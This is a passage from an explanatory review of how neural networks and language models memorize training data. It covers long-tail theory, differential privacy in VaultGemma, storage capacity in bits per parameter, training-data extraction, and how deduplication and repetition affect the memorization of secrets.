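In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and measured how strongly each image was memorized by how much including it in training raised accuracy on that image. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of random images. The gap is modest, but the memorized images contributed more than random ones even though they include outliers and mislabeled images.

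More specifically, the long-tail view predicts that single training examples should matter for single test examples. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% and accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%.

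Some of this benefit is an artifact of how people assembled the dataset. The training images with the largest influence, above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were smaller, and in most of those cases the training and test images showed similar but separate scenes.

Feldman and Zhang also retrained only the last layer of a finished network. In that test, 38 training images counted as memorized, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. In associative memory terms, the earlier layers had already mapped unusual images to keys close to those of other images in their class, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

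*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests the effect of suppressing memorization with a training penalty. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately unequal class sizes, the penalized network did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty only sometimes improved accuracy. This supports the link between rarity and memorization, although a class with 80 images is much less rare than a single example.

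### Storing the irrelevant parts

A label is only a small part of an example. But for a language model, each next token is a label and the text before it is the example, so memorizing the labels at successive positions means memorizing the passage. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs a simple version of this task in which an accurate model has to store nearly everything.

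Each type has its own random string of d bits. A training example consists of the type's name and a random-length prefix of its string, with some bits flipped at random. The model must predict the next bit that follows another prefix of the same string. If there are as many types as examples, about 37% of the examples are the only ones of their type. A single copy isn't enough to identify which bits are wrong, and a test prefix can end at any position, so any stored bit might be needed.

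Brown and colleagues proved that, as a model's error approaches the lowest achievable, the model must contain nearly all the information in these single examples. With d = 1,000 and 10% of the bits flipped, a typical example has about 500 bits. Someone who already had the correct strings would still need about 235 bits to specify which positions were flipped, and the model has to hold nearly all of that useless information too. The proof applies to every training method and every kind of model.

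The need to memorize weakens as data accumulate, because additional copies reveal the errors. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds that memorization is necessary in a related family of problems when only one relevant example is available.

To test whether an outsider could recover the stored information, Brown and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 examples of 1,000 bits each. The type determined only about 17% of an example's bits, and the rest were random. Their attack started from a random string and set each bit in turn to the value that made the classifier more confident in a chosen label. It recovered essentially every bit of the single examples from a linear classifier and 94% from a small neural network. A second attack, which tested each bit in many random strings, recovered 98% from the network. In one training run, an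 attack could already recover almost 90% of the bits while the network still misclassified nearly all new examples of those types.

### Does the argument cover a random secret?

Maria's door code may appear on one web page and help predict nothing else. The case for memorizing it rests on uncertainty about which details will be useful. A door code looks much like a shop's phone number, which other pages may repeat, and one copy of each doesn't show which will recur. Brown and colleagues identify the training method's inability to separate useful details from irrelevant ones as the crucial ingredient of their result. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help with new combinations of rare features, which widens the range of details that might be useful.

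But the surrounding words often show what kind of string follows. If a string comes after "password:", the relevant prior is that for passwords, and few passwords recur in unrelated documents. Feldman proved that failing to fit single examples barely increases error when no type has a frequency anywhere near 1/n. In the small case above, a model that could recognize the extremely rare types would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring them all. A model could likewise treat passwords as unpredictable and remain almost as accurate on new text.

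The theorems also concern single examples as a group. A nearly optimal model must retain most of them, but it can lose any particular one, because getting one wrong adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the error in the Zipf calculation.

The stronger argument is that models don't need to memorize secrets, at least those that the context identifies as secrets. But ordinary training lowers the loss on all of the training text, including passwords, and memorizing Maria's code lowers that loss even if the code never appears again. The long-tail view therefore explains why developers would favor methods that memorize secrets as a by-product, but it doesn't predict which secrets a given model will retain.

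### Limiting the influence of one record

A limit on a model's capacity does little to protect an individual secret. Even a model that can store only a tiny fraction of its training text has room for millions of passwords, and the limit does not determine which ones it stores.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record. If two training sets differ in one record, then for any set of possible trained models, the probability that training produces a model in that set can differ between the two by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. This limit holds regardless of what the other records contain or how much capacity the model has.

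The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to limit the length of each record's gradient and add random noise to the sum before every update. In the learning-speed view, this limits how much one presentation of a record can change the weights, and the noise partly masks that change. Feldman showed that a differentially private model predicts a random label correctly with a probability of at most e^ε times the success probability of the best guess made without the record, plus δ. For a four-digit code and ε = 2, the limit is 7.4 in 10,000, averaged over the possible codes.

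Differential privacy reduces accuracy mostly on rare types. In one of Feldman's examples, with two groups of 5,000 types each and a privacy level of ε = 1.8, the group with 50,000 training examples loses at least 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the group with 10,000 loses at least 3.5.

### VaultGemma

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a billion-parameter Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They point out that using differential privacy only during fine-tuning would leave the original training data unprotected, because the model might already have memorized secrets from it.

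To measure memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the sample's next 50 tokens. They found no matches, even allowing differences of up to 10%. Zero matches in a million samples suggests a rate below about 3 in a million for text of this kind. The non-private models in the same family all had detectable rates, but these were already low. *Gemma 2* (2024), which covers models trained with the same data mixture, reports rates below 0.1%.

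The test is weaker evidence about secrets, because it used ordinary training text and would miss a code that ranked high among the candidates but did not appear in the output. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports no personal information in the memorized output of its non-private models either. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence that VaultGemma protects a secret found in one sequence.

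The table gives benchmark scores in percent for three models: VaultGemma, a non-private model of the same size, and an older, somewhat larger non-private model.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social common sense) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

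VaultGemma comes closest to Gemma 3 on common sense and falls furthest behind on trivia. The long-tail view predicts this pattern, since many trivia answers appear in few documents. But Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared VaultGemma with a non-private model that had the same data mixture but twice as many parameters. Both models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, and the researchers used an automated check to measure the percentage of claims that were correct. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and the non-private model 50.3%. GPT-2, which predates the reference articles, scored 39.1%.

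### Secrets in many records

The guarantee weakens quickly when a secret occurs in several records, because each additional record multiplies the allowed factor by e^ε. For a four-digit code and VaultGemma's ε of 2, the limits are as follows.

| Sequences containing the code | Highest average chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 or more | No limit |

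Separate copies of a sequence count against these limits, but repeated presentations of one copy don't, because the guarantee covers the whole training run. Sinha and colleagues sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times but sampled some documents up to seven times, and they treat the resulting copies as separate records. A code on a single web page could therefore have no meaningful guarantee if the page entered the data seven times.

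Actual protection can be much better than these limits. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes over the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even when a fact was shown 900 times. Yet at ε = 13 the formal limit guarantees no protection for a four-digit code, even if it appears only once. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2, probably because each update combined about 518,000 sequences, enough for widely repeated information to stand out from the noise. A password copied onto enough pages would also stand out.

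## Do language models run out of storage?

The interference view assumes that the training data exceed a model's memory capacity, and the ample-capacity view assumes that they do not. Researchers can test these assumptions by training models on data that contain a known amount of information and measuring how many bits the weights retain. Most counts lie between about 0.5 and 4 bits per parameter, which is far too few to store a modern training set word for word. These counts do not show which sequences a model has stored.

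### Memorization measured by compression

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by how much a model helps to compress a text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can encode a text in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability a model gives the text. A model that has never seen Maria's four-digit door code gives it a probability of 1/10,000, so encoding it takes 13.3 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.66, encoding it takes 0.6 bits, and the model has memorized the difference of 12.7 bits.

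General knowledge accounts for some of the bits that a trained model saves on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the bits it saves beyond those saved by a reference model that represents this knowledge. For random strings, the reference is the distribution that generated them.

A secret's exposure is also at least the number of its bits that the model has memorized. If a model gives a secret a probability of p, at most 1/p candidates can be equally or more probable, so the secret ranks no lower than 1/p. A random nine-digit number contains about 30 bits. If a model has memorized 20 of them, the number is among the top 1,000 or so candidates, and its exposure is at least 20.

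### Random strings: 3.6 bits per parameter

To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 options. Each token contains 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits, and no general pattern helps to predict the tokens. The models memorized small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings.

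The researchers also used this figure to predict how much a model would memorize when they changed the length of the strings or the size of the vocabulary, and their average error was below 2%. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so training used little of the added precision. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

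Morris and colleagues trained a model with about a million parameters on 16,384 strings, which contained roughly three times as much information as the model could hold. How well the model compressed each string followed a bell curve, with little overlap between training strings and new ones. This indicates that it had memorized part of nearly every string, on average about 230 of the 704 bits, rather than keeping some strings and dropping the rest. An overloaded linear memory behaves similarly, since its correct answers no longer rank first but still rank high. A string with 230 memorized bits still has a probability of only about 2⁻⁴⁷⁴, so nobody could extract it by sampling, although its low loss would show that it was in the training data.

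### Real text beyond capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token sequences of web text, after removing every duplicate. Memorization again rose until the data filled the model's capacity, then fell. They attribute the drop to the model replacing details of individual sequences with patterns that many sequences share. The model's predictions of new text got worse as the data approached capacity and began to improve once the data exceeded it.

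The amount of training data also affected extraction. Models trained on very little data completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on a lot of data completed training sequences about as often as sequences they had never seen, so nearly all their successes came from predictable text rather than memorization.

Some sequences are exceptions to these averages. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, the sequences with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. The training sequence with the rarest words was a Japanese sentence, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Of the 20 most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in languages other than English. Some of these scores could be too high, because if the reference model predicts Japanese poorly, the trained model's general ability to predict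 Japanese is counted as memorization. But that would not explain how the model could reproduce a whole sentence from one token.

The long-tail and learning-speed views both predict such exceptions, the latter because surprising text causes large errors and therefore large weight changes. A door code in an English sentence is a less obvious case, because its digits are common tokens and only their order is unusual.

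### A scaling law for membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method is to guess that it was if the model's loss on the text is below a cutoff. Morris and colleagues scored this method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve as a function of the model's capacity divided by the number of training sequences. They fitted the curve to small models and tested it on two larger ones.

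| Capacity per 64-token sequence | Predicted score | Model with 124 million parameters | Model with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 74 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law predicts a membership inference score of 0.5 for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as most current ones are. This prediction applies to average sequences, so it does not mean the Japanese sentence would be safe. Membership inference also succeeds more often than extraction. In some of the experiments, it scored 0.97 when the extraction rate was zero.

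### Facts and the number of exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They wrote biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each person's birth date, university, employer and other attributes, which came to about 48 bits per person, excluding the name. They counted only the tokens that state facts, and usually reworded the biography every time the model saw it. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

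These bits represent facts rather than wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Those texts have about 20 billion words, so the model's 14 billion bits come to 0.7 bits per word, too few to store the texts themselves.

Most secrets occur far fewer than 100 times, so the effect of the number of exposures matters more here than the maximum capacity. The random-string experiments by Morris and colleagues also show this effect. Every model trained on about 2 billion strings in total, counting repeats. One model trained on 8 million different strings saw each about 256 times and stored only a little over half as many bits as it did with smaller sets. A low total of stored bits can therefore mean that training ended too early rather than that the model was full.

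Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the effect of mixing the useful biographies with seven times as much text about other people. When the other text described 100 million people, few of whom appeared often, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to each useful biography. At 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. When the other text described only 1,000 people, whose biographies appeared repeatedly, the capacity for useful facts did not fall.

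The interference view predicts almost the opposite. The biographies of the 100,000 useful people, seen 100 times each, contribute 10⁹ to the sum of squared counts. The 1,000 repeated people would appear about 70,000 times each and contribute about 5 × 10¹² in total, raising the critical count 70-fold. The 100 million rarely repeated people would contribute only about 10⁸ and hardly change it. The observed result probably differs because gradient descent soon stops changing the weights for text the model already predicts, while new people keep causing errors.

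### When width grows only logarithmically

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the idea that transformers store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize N random facts without error. Each fact was a triple such as "Paris, capital of, France", and every entity had its own token. The models saw each fact up to 40,000 times, and an automated search tuned the learning rate and several other training settings.

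The width d that a model needed, meaning the length of its internal vectors, grew only logarithmically:

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Once the number of facts, N, is large, doubling it requires only about two more dimensions. A statistical test rejected the alternatives to this relationship that Basareh and colleagues considered, including a power law. If the same relationship held for secrets in a language model, a slightly wider model could store many times more of them.

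The formula leaves out the embedding table, which gained rows as well as columns because the number of entities grew with the number of facts.

| Facts | Width (average) | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

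A 32-bit number cannot hold 152 bits, so most of the information must be in the table, as in the models that store facts in the geometry of their embeddings. Counting all parameters, capacity levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues shrank the table by going from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which kept the number of facts at 9,216. The required width rose from 6 to 45. By their formula for the parameter count, the parameters outside the table increased from 522 to about 25,000. Counting all parameters, this comes to about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so the other weights had to store what the table no longer could.

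The results don't conflict on total capacity because one concerns the width of a model whose vocabulary grows with the data, and the other all of its parameters. A language model's vocabulary is fixed before training, so another secret doesn't add another row of parameters. Basareh and colleagues say they did not test whether the logarithmic growth continues with a table of fixed size.

They show that poor training can make a model appear to have run out of storage. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width required to store N facts grew roughly as N^0.75, so the number of parameters outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. They also trained models on facts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In the largest set, the most common of 12,480 facts appeared 12,480 times as often as the rarest, yet the required width grew much as it did with equal frequencies.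 A linear memory that stored these facts in proportion to their frequency would lose nearly all of them. With enough training, a transformer can evidently store common and rare facts together, although even the rarest fact here could have up to 40,000 exposures.

### Why the measurements differ

| Study | What the models stored | Presentations of each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
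| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 20,000 or more near capacity | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | 1 |

The number of presentations explains only some of the differences, and the criterion for memorization probably matters too. Basareh and colleagues required a model to get every fact right, while Morris and colleagues also counted bits from strings that a model had only partly memorized.

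Other experiments have found lower capacities. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random bit strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity again grew linearly with model size.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how a measure of memorization can miss partial learning. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a finished model. With the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured storage was zero for the largest set of random strings, even though training had shortened the average code for unseen random strings from 1,068 bits to about 840. The measure counts a training string only once its code is shorter than 704 bits, and no string in that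 set fell below this threshold within the training budget.

### Square-root bounds

Theory also seems to allow much more than linear capacity. Kajitsuka and Sato proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can memorize labels for N sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million yes-or-no labels would then take on the order of a thousand parameters.

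In their construction, a small network turns each token into a number, and attention averages these numbers to give each sequence its own identifier. A deep feed-forward network then looks up the label for that identifier. Each of its weights is a very long number whose digits store many labels in a row, and successive layers extract the digits of the right label.

But each parameter needs about √N bits, so the √N parameters contain about N bits in total. No method could use far fewer bits, since N arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain N bits. Kajitsuka and Sato also show that if each parameter has only Nᵉ bits, with e between 0 and 1/2, their construction needs about N^(1−e) parameters. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters needed again grows roughly linearly with N. An embedding table adds at least one parameter for every token in the vocabulary.

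Trained models store far less information than even ordinary numerical precision allows. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models storing 2 bits of information per parameter lost none of it when their parameters were rounded to 8 bits after training, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored information to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Could a Hopfield network of GPT-3's size hold its training data?

Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik (2024) estimate in *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks* that a Hopfield network with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, could memorize 3.4 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3's training data, which they put at 500 billion tokens, would take up only about 7% of that capacity.

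The estimate matches the formula N/(2 ln N) with N = 175 billion, but N in that formula is the number of neurons, while a network's parameters are the connections between them. A Hopfield network with 175 billion neurons would have about 3 × 10²² connections. With 175 billion connections, it would have only about 418,000 neurons and, by the formula, could store about 16,000 patterns.

The patterns also have the wrong length. A Hopfield pattern contains one bit per neuron, or 418,000 bits in the smaller network. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a sequence of 2,048 tokens takes about 32,000 bits, so each pattern has room for 13 sequences. The network could hold roughly 210,000 sequences, or 430 million tokens. The training data would be over a thousand times too large for the network, rather than filling 7% of it.

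A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. At 32,000 bits each, 3.4 billion sequences contain about 10¹⁴ bits, or over 600 bits for each of GPT-3's parameters. Härmä and colleagues also apply the rule of 2 bits per parameter, which gives GPT-3 a capacity of 44 gigabytes, but their 3.4 billion sequences would need about 14,000.

### From a total to a single secret

Morris and colleagues mention a more recent model, from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits:

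29 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

GPT-3 would have about 1.3 bits per token by the same calculation, so the load varies widely between models. If a good model of English still needs 3 bits to encode a typical token, the 8-billion-parameter model could memorize at most about 10 billion tokens word for word, or one in 1,500 of its training tokens. The real number must be lower, because the same weights also store grammar and general knowledge. The figure of 3.6 bits also comes from models with no more than 20 million parameters, trained on the same strings thousands of times. But even if the capacity were a hundred times larger, the model could not store its whole training set.

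This rules out the strongest form of the ample-capacity view, in which a model has room for everything it reads. The model could still store any particular secret, since the 30 bits of a random nine-digit identity number are only about one billionth of its capacity.

The average of 0.002 bits per token would protect the nine-digit number only if the model divided its storage evenly across tokens. The number would then get about 0.02 bits and be almost as hard to guess as before. The overloaded models did divide their storage fairly evenly among random strings, but those strings were all equally common and unpredictable. When trained on real text, the same kind of model reproduced the Japanese sentence but stored almost nothing specific about most other sequences.

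A model can also fail to store facts when it has spare capacity. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained small transformers on facts from a medical database. A one-layer model learned 46,811 of 50,000 facts, while another with the same design learned 86,776 of 100,000. The first model missed over 3,000 facts even though it apparently had room for them, and the researchers could not explain why.

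## Does repetition act as a threshold? Extraction and deduplication studies

A model has room for any single secret, so whether it memorizes one may depend on how many copies appear in its training data. The interference view predicts a critical repetition count and how sharply retrieval should improve around it. In the earlier example with d = 1,000, a pair with 8 copies had about a 5% chance of retrieval, and a pair with 19 copies had about a 95% chance. If the 50 retrievals for a 50-token passage succeed or fail independently, the chance of reproducing the whole passage should rise from 5% to 95% between about 19 and 24 copies.

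### Repeated links in GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples, inspected 1,800 that looked likely to be copies, and confirmed with OpenAI that 604 contained training text. Most of the 604 were news, licenses, error logs and the like, but 16 gave contact details of private individuals. Some of the 604 were random strings that occurred in only one document. In the nine such cases the researchers list, the string appeared between 10 and 311 times in that document.

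One page in the training data listed many Reddit links in the same format but repeated some far more often than others, creating a natural experiment on repetition. The researchers prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the beginning shared by all the links and generated 10,000 continuations from each model. If a link did not appear, they gave the model part of it and searched more thoroughly (labeled "with help" in the table).

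| Occurrences of the link | 1.5 billion parameters | About 340 million | About 120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with help |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with help | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two links) | yes | with help | no |
| 35 | yes | with help | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 8 to 17 (three links) | no | no | no |

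The largest model behaved as the interference view predicts, with a jump between 17 and 33 occurrences. The middle model did not, since with help it produced a link that occurred 35 times but failed on one that occurred 72 times. The critical counts of these two links must therefore differ by more than a factor of two, even though the links have the same format and come from the same page.

The critical count should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. If it is 17 to 33 for the largest model, it should be about 36 to 69 for the middle one and 60 to 117 for the smallest. The middle model's unaided results fit this reasonably well. The smallest model does much worse than predicted, since without help it could not produce even the link that occurred 359 times.

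These counts are hard to apply to other data. GPT-2's training made about 12 passes over the text, so 33 occurrences amount to roughly 400 presentations. But many repeats on one page probably fell within the same stretch of input, where the model could copy a link instead of memorizing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that such repeats add little to what a model memorizes.

### A smooth rise from 2 to 900 copies

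Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition on a much larger scale. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on sequences from the models' 825 gigabytes of public training text. They grouped the sequences by length and repetition count and drew 1,000 from each group, about 500,000 in all, because a random sample would have contained few heavily repeated sequences. They counted a sequence as extractable if greedy decoding reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly from the tokens before them.

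The share of extractable sequences rose in proportion to the logarithm of the repetition count, from 2 copies to 900. Given 150 tokens of context, the model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of the sequences that had 100 copies. Text that a model could predict without memorizing it explains only a small part of such results. GPT-2, which had different training data, completed about 6% of the test sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

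Extraction also rose with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Under the square-root rule, ten times as many weights should help as much as 3.2 times as many copies, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in copies would then have to add 38 points. A straight line that steep would rise from 0% to 100% between 2 and 900 copies, which is about the steepest rise possible over that range. If the real line is flatter, model size matters more than the rule predicts, as it seemed to for the smallest GPT-2. Tirumala and colleagues also found that larger models learn faster from each presentation, an effect the rule does not include.

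Exceptions to the trend show that repetition count alone is a poor guide to what a model will reproduce. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced some rare sequences, mostly ones that were easy to complete. It failed to reproduce some sequences that occurred thousands of times, often only because it got a few unimportant characters wrong. In a separate test, T5 models, which learn by filling in blanks, reproduced sequences with 138 to 158 copies, which were mainly whitespace, more easily than sequences with 159 to 196.

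*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a somewhat narrower transition for a single kind of text. It tested how accurately a model recalled the bibliographic details of scientific papers, using each paper's citation count as a stand-in for its repetition count. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It varied widely among papers with 90 to 1,248 citations, and recall was nearly verbatim above that range. The transition still covers a factor of 14, compared with 1.3 in the calculation for 50-token passages.

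### Ten copies and a thousand times the output

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had models generate text without a prompt from the training data and counted how often each training sequence appeared in the output. The models wrote a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, compared with ten times as often if they had reproduced text at its true frequency. Output frequency rose more than proportionally with the number of copies for every model, sequence length and sampling method they tried.

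Such a steep rise doesn't require a threshold, because small increases in each token's probability can produce it. Kandpal and colleagues counted sequences of 100 characters, or roughly 40 tokens. If each token becomes 19% more probable on average, the whole sequence becomes about 1,000 times as probable, since 1.19⁴⁰ is about 1,000.

They also found that doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled how often the model generated training sequences, whatever their repetition count. This is evidence against the plain interference view, on which extra passes make no difference. At the rate above, the model generates a sequence about eight times as often when its copies are doubled. A factor of two is expected because the model should start the passage twice as often. The remaining factor of four is close to the roughly threefold effect of doubling the passes, so the total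 number of presentations seems to matter more than a sequence's share of the data.

Text that appears only once in the training data leaves a weaker trace than repeated text, but some of it can be detected. Kandpal and colleagues tested three membership inference methods for telling whether a sequence generated by a model was copied from its training data or new. Scores reached 0.90 for heavily repeated sequences but stayed close to chance for those with one copy. However, when set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of new text, the best method identified 10% of the single-copy sequences.

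### Removing duplicates

If repetition drives memorization, deduplication should reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained separate models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on two deduplicated versions. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in the original collection. For one version, the researchers removed exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, and for the other, they removed pages that were nearly identical to another page. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the researchers counted the tokens that belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more.

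| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Nearly identical pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts from the first and last of these models and found about 20 times less training text in the output of the deduplicated one. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models with prompts from the training data. Removing exact repeats lowered the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2% among sequences that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original collection, but did not lower it among those that had occurred more than about 100 times.

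The last result seems odd, because a passage should behave like any other single-copy text once its repeats are gone. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication was incomplete. A text copied hundreds of times usually also exists in many slightly altered forms, which a search for exact matches misses. If this explanation is right, altered copies strengthen a memory much as exact ones do.

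### Why secrets survive exact deduplication

The search for exact repeats sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts repeated passages next to each other, and the program removes a copy if the match is at least 50 tokens long. But a sentence such as "Maria's door code is 2893" has only about ten tokens. If it occurs in an email, a rental listing and three chat logs, the surrounding words differ each time, so no match reaches 50 tokens and all five copies remain. A shorter minimum would catch more secrets but also delete many ordinary phrases.

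Comparing whole pages does not help with such copies either. The method used by Lee and colleagues breaks each page into overlapping runs of five tokens and computes s, the share of all the runs on two pages that the pages have in common. The probability that the pages become candidates for removal is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This is over 99% for s = 0.8, but only about 0.04% for s = 0.5. Two pages that share nothing except a door code have an s close to zero.

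Form letters and other templates raise the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues found one group of 250,933 nearly identical pages in C4, and pages in such groups often differ only in names, dates or places. If each page also contained a different person's code, the page comparison would delete nearly all the codes along with the pages. The exact search would remove the shared wording wherever it ran to at least 50 tokens and leave the codes. Removing duplicate pages also misses repeats within a single page. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's training data, but the page with hundreds of copies of the same link remained.

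A model can also form a strong memory of text that never repeats word for word. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for functions that a model had reproduced in different code with the same behavior. They counted a function only if an earlier version of the model, or a closely related model without the same exposure, could not reproduce it this way. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions qualified, depending on the model and programming language. These functions were associated with many variants of the same logic in the training data, which a search for matching text would miss.

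Deduplication may also matter more than it used to. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), developers now have too little new text for their available computing power, which makes leftover repeats more likely.

### Hubble: inserting texts a known number of times

In ordinary training data, text that appears 500 times is more likely to be a license or a menu than text that appears five times, and it has more altered versions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this confound by inserting their own texts and choosing at random how often each would occur. They inserted book passages, encyclopedia passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions, most of them 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed pages that already contained any of these texts. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100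 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the smaller training set.

The number of copies at which memorization became visible depended on the measure. On three sets of test questions, the models trained on the smaller collection answered correctly more often after a single copy. For encyclopedia passages, four copies measurably lowered the loss of the larger of these models, but exact reproduction increased only at 16. After 16 copies of a biography, that model could almost always fill in a missing personal detail when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. A single critical count cannot describe all these results, but a memory that strengthens with each copy could, because some tests require a stronger memory than others.

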